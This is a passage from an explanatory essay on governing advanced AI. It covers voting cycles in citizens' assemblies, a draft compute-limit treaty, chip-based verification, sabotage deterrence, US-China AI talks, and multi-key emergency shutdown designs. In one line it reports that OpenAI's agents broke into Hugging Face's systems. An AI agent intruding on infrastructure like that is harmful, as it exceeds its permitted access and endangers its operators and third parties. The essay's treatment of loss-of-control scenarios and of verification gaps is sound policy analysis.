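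Companies may object that assemblies take too long. The Irish assembly spent about five months on abortion, while Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. A standing assembly could answer much faster because its members would already know the basics. People who want AI to slow down will also give little weight to an objection about waiting.

### When there is no majority to find

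Even a well-informed public with binding power might have no collective preference. Condorcet described the problem in 1785, in the work that contains his jury theorem. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three of the paths like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Racing | Pacing | Prohibition |
| Group B | Pacing | Prohibition | Racing |
| Group C | Prohibition | Racing | Pacing |

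Groups A and C prefer racing to pacing, A and B prefer pacing to prohibition, and B and C prefer prohibition to racing. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle in which each path loses to another by two to one, even though every voter's ranking is consistent.

If an assembly votes on two of the paths and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends entirely on the order.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
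|---|---|---|---|
| Racing or pacing | Racing | Racing or prohibition | Prohibition |
| Pacing or prohibition | Pacing | Pacing or racing | Racing |
| Prohibition or racing | Prohibition | Prohibition or pacing | Pacing |

The path left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who favours racing only has to hold it back until the final vote. Voters who see this coming can vote tactically. In the first row, members of Group A know that racing will lose the final vote to prohibition, which they like least, so they should vote for pacing at the start. Pacing then wins both votes. But tactical voting produces prohibition in the second row and racing in the third, so the outcome still depends on the order of the votes.

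The cycle disappears if everyone ranks the paths by speed, with each person having a favourite speed and liking a path less the further it is from that speed in either direction. Groups A and B fit this pattern, but Group C does not because it ranks pacing, the middle option, last. If Group C ranked pacing second, pacing would beat racing with the votes of B and C, and prohibition with the votes of A and B, whatever order the votes were held in.

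The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. When an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourite speed, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. If someone proposes a faster path, the middle voter and everyone on the slower side will oppose it, and together they are a majority. A slower path loses in the same way, because the middle voter and everyone on the faster side will oppose it.

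Group C's ranking is unusual but not irrational. Someone might think superintelligence is just as dangerous when it arrives slowly, so pacing delays the cures and gives away the lead without making anyone safer. They would want a ban, or a race if a ban weren't possible.

Few Americans seem to think this way at present. In the AI Policy Institute's three pairings, mandatory standards beat both a ban and no regulation, and the ban beat no regulation, so there was no cycle. The cycle above would require a majority to prefer racing to pacing, but only 8% of voters preferred no regulation to standards. The comparison is rough, because standards need not slow AI development, but it suggests that a middle course could win a fair vote whatever the order of the options.

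That conclusion is safest when speed is the only issue. Voters may also care about who controls AI, and someone who wants AI development to slow down may still prefer a race to a pause enforced by Trump's appointees. With two or more issues, people no longer rank the options along one line, and cycles can return. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that if voters always vote for the option they prefer, whoever controls the agenda can then usually lead them from any option to almost any other through a series of majority votes. An assembly on AI therefore needs some say over its own agenda, but a company at level 1 sets the agenda itself.

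## Decisions between states

Even a unanimous citizens' assembly in the United States could not bind a developer in China. States can restrain one another only by agreement or by threat, and with nuclear weapons they have relied on both.

### What an agreement would contain

An agreement on the direction of AI needs a limit that every party can recognise. "Superintelligence" would be as hard to define in a treaty as it is in a bill before Congress, so detailed proposals usually limit the computation used in a training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published a draft treaty in 2025 as part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Its ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the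 Sanders and Casar bill, and developers probably exceeded that ceiling before 2023.

The parties also need a way to check on one another and a response to violations. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty of more than 14 points deters a state from breaking an agreement its rival is keeping. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 28 points.

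States find penalties hard to accept. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. China could make a similar complaint about any limit that freezes an American lead in AI.

The limit also has to change over time. It would have to fall as training becomes more efficient, just to stay equally strict, and rise if researchers learned to build stronger systems safely. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets two thirds of its members tighten the limits on a chemical it already controls, and the change binds those who voted against it. States may be unwilling to accept such a rule for a technology as valuable as AI.

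Countries that give something up will want something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could offer access to approved models and to the medicines they help discover. Without such an offer, a country could stay outside the agreement and make money by hosting the data centres that members forbid.

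### What inspectors could check

Verification could start with chips, because few factories make the best ones. Each chip would get an entry in a register when it left the factory, and inspectors would count the chips at each data centre. Between visits, a trusted server could send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia developed similar location software in 2025.

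Chips that are already missing are a bigger problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. By Barnett's figures, that many could be enough for a frontier training run.

Large data centres are hard to hide. With cooling, 100,000 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, which shows up in electricity records, and satellites can photograph the building. But 1,000 chips draw only about 1.4 megawatts, no more than some ordinary factories, and they could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about a month. The draft treaty therefore covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen would need about five years to reach the ceiling.

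Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre have been doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training run, and they would repeat short stretches to see whether these produced the same weights. They would not have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips took part in a secret run and inspectors checked n chips at random, the chance of catching at least one would be

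1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips were involved, checking 300 would expose the run about 95% of the time.

No government yet uses a system for verifying international AI agreements. Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually rely on six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment, which would have to withstand tampering by the government that owns the building where it is installed.

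| What inspectors want to know | What they could use now | What they cannot do reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images and electricity records | Find hidden clusters of a few hundred chips |
| Who has the chips | Factory and customs records, and counts on site | Account for chips that disappeared before tracking began |
| What the chips are doing | Developers' reports, visits and staff interviews | Prove it without exposing secrets |
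| Whether methods are becoming more efficient | Whistleblowers and spies | Rule out secret research |

Developers' reports help only if inspectors can test them, and training is becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a lot of text while it trains, which can look much like serving customers. An agreement signed today would have to rely more on people inside companies, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR does, than on monitoring built into chips. That might be enough to enforce a waiting period for the largest models, but it would be much less reliable for a ban that has to last decades while training gets cheaper.

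### Who would have the votes

Proposals for an international AI body are usually modeled on an existing institution. The main models differ in what their members do together and how they vote.

| Model | What members do | Who decides | How they vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Let inspectors check national programmes | A board of 35 states | One vote each |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Do research together | A council of all members | One vote each, whatever they pay |
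| Intelsat, the original satellite consortium | Own and run a shared business | A board of investors | In proportion to investment, up to 40% |
| Treaty banning superintelligence | Refrain from building it | The parties | By whatever rule they agree on, often consensus |

The IAEA model leaves development with companies and states. It can miss secret work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme alongside its declared sites. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept inspections only voluntarily. The same exemption in an AI treaty would leave out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

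A joint AI laboratory modeled on CERN would slow the race only if its members closed or limited their own frontier projects. Otherwise it would be one more competitor. If each member had an equal vote, small states could outvote those that supplied nearly all the chips, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that.

Intelsat, the international satellite organization, weighted its members' votes. The United States began with about 61% of them in 1964 and lost its majority as other countries used the satellites more. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for AI in 2025. Suppose five members hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the weighted votes. If each member had one vote instead, the three smallest could outvote the two largest. Under weighted voting, the largest needs only one partner, which can be any member except the smallest, and the others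 can defeat it only if all four unite. These terms give a leading state much more reason to join, but they also give the most power to whoever is already ahead.

A treaty banning superintelligence settles most of the question when states sign it, but they must still decide when to lift the ban. If lifting it requires consensus, one mistaken or self-interested government can keep the ban in place forever. If a majority is enough, that majority may lift the ban over the objections of states that still think superintelligence will kill their citizens.

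### A halt or a threat of sabotage

States might also never reach an agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's governance team, compares four scenarios. In the first, governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it to halt frontier development until researchers can justify resuming, which might take decades. In the second, the US government races to gain control of AI worldwide. In the third, governments continue to regulate companies lightly. In the fourth, states slow one another down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

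| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's own judgments, and it considers a halt the most credible way to avoid extinction. It argues that a national project requires too many things to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, align the AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone at home from seizing power with it. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, all seven would succeed about 21% of the time.

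But a halt would also work only if both great powers agreed, inspectors found hidden clusters, the agreement lasted, and researchers used the time well. The low rating for war seems to depend on every major power wanting the halt. If one refused, the others would have to let it continue or stop it by force, and using force would look a lot like the sabotage scenario.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from using AI to bid for dominance. A state that sees a rival making such a bid can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, if that fails, attack the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They also recommend keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and making their own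 country more competitive in AI.

This approach has the advantage of requiring little trust and no treaty. But MIRI's team points out that it works only if rivals can monitor and damage one another's projects. Each project's security would have to stop terrorists while still letting foreign spies in. If a breakthrough needed few chips, rivals might be unable to detect the project or bomb it.

Mistakes would also be dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. If spies recognise 90% of those and wrongly suspect 5% of the rest, they will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A false alarm that leads to an inspection wastes time, but one that leads to an attack on a data centre could start a war. Supporters of deterrence can reply that governments would begin with quiet, limited sabotage and would rarely have to carry out a clear threat. Even so, the threat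 makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreed limit than as a replacement for one, because with an agreed limit states would at least know what provokes an attack.

Since the paper appeared, Wang has become Meta's chief AI officer. In a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Deterrence does little to prevent that loss of control if the rival that might intervene also believes the project is safe.

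### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping created a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither text limits AI development.

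The channel could still prevent a war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack if stray AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. This worry is realistic after what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But the governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

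In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. There is some precedent for such talks leading to further agreements. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, and that August they signed a treaty with Britain banning most nuclear tests.

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September and that the next was due on 27 November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No agreement from the November round appears to have been published.

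Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement is at least the beginning of a limit, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

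KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super". He gave no details. This is a change from September, when he said that AI's only guardrail should be a smart president, though in Shenzhen he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

The week of the meeting, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to China from abroad. China objected, but such controls could become part of a bargain in which China gets chips in exchange for letting inspectors count them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The evidence so far supports him, since the two governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to slow it.

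### Britain's compact and the United Nations

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". His office lists four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public.

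The guardrails cover reporting and independent checks, but they don't limit capability or set penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and these may make the guardrails more precise. The institute has the expertise, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget.

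Burnham hopes to sign the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He concedes that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute told him that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. At its recent rate, Anthropic could finish training around ten more models before the summit.

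He also needs the United States and China. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that Britain may avoid any major move in Miami. One official likened the plan to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could agree on shared tests and bar untested models from its members' markets, but it could not stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

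The United Nations includes nearly every state but has even less power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The members serve as individuals and summarise research without recommending policies. The dialogue gives all governments a place to discuss AI. Neither body covers military uses. The panel could still help with a treaty, because states are more likely to agree on a limit if they first accept the same account of the danger.

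### Agreeing with authoritarian states

Critics of any agreement with China say that an authoritarian government will cheat. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme on a huge scale. A democracy with a free press would find it harder to hide such a programme, so an agreement might restrain only the democracy.

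Supporters of an AI agreement can point to the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States left in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. The treaty did not prevent cheating forever, but for decades each side could see that most of the missiles were gone. Under an AI agreement, states would need to detect cheating early enough to respond, which is difficult if a hidden project can get dangerously far ahead in months. This is a reason to set the limit well below the point of danger.

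A second complaint is that the Chinese Communist Party would gain a say over free societies. If lifting a limit required China's consent, China could delay a medicine that American patients needed. But the United States would gain the same power over China, and a narrow limit on training would give neither government a say over the other's elections or newspapers. The complaint is much stronger against a shared enterprise, whose members would have to agree on what their AI may tell people and whom it should obey.

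One remedy is to let the limit expire after a few years unless all parties renew it. No country could then hold another back permanently, though each might prepare to race as the deadline approached. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone would see a Chinese veto over building it as a minor drawback, while someone who puts the risk at 0.12% would reasonably reject such a veto.

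### Everyone outside the room

An agreement between the United States and China would be the most effective one available. In 2025, the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China hosted about 15%. But the two countries have only about 21% of the world's people, and under the all-affected principle the other 79% should also have a say in whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

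Supporters of a small agreement can answer that negotiations among nearly 200 states might finish too late. The possible delay justifies starting with two states if they agree to hold back, but not if they agree to launch a superintelligence together and put everyone else at risk.

Outsiders also have reason to distrust promises that they will benefit later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate disarmament, and more than half a century later they still have their weapons. The Montreal Protocol offers a better model. When its members vote to tighten a limit, the two-thirds majority must include most of the developing countries and most of the others, so neither group can outvote the other. An AI agreement could start with the countries that have the chips and require both majorities to raise the limit.

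### The power to enforce

Somebody will want to misuse a body that can stop dangerous AI anywhere. If the body could switch off chips remotely, as in Buterin's emergency proposal, whoever controlled it could disable a rival's economy. It would also know the location and activity of every large data centre. MIRI's team sees a medium risk of a lasting bad regime even in its preferred scenario.

States can use inspections to spy. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. Baker and colleagues warn that AI verification needs protections against abuse. Inspectors who learned how a frontier model worked would have information far more valuable than the location of a missile.

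Dividing the power helps. Inspectors could report violations, a separate council could judge them, and the member states could impose the penalties. An emergency shutdown could require several keys held by different parties. Suppose seven countries hold keys, each with an independent 10% chance of being willing to abuse its key and an 80% chance of responding properly in a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that enough holders would abuse them | Chance that a shutdown works in an emergency |
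|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 85% |

Requiring four of the seven keys protects much better than requiring two and has little downside in an emergency. But the holders would not really be independent, because allies vote together and a superpower can put pressure on small states. If three holders always follow a patron that has no key, that patron needs only one more country to shut down its rivals. If the patron also has a key, it needs no other help.

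 Members could reduce that danger by choosing the key holders from rival blocs, so that no superpower could count on a majority of them.
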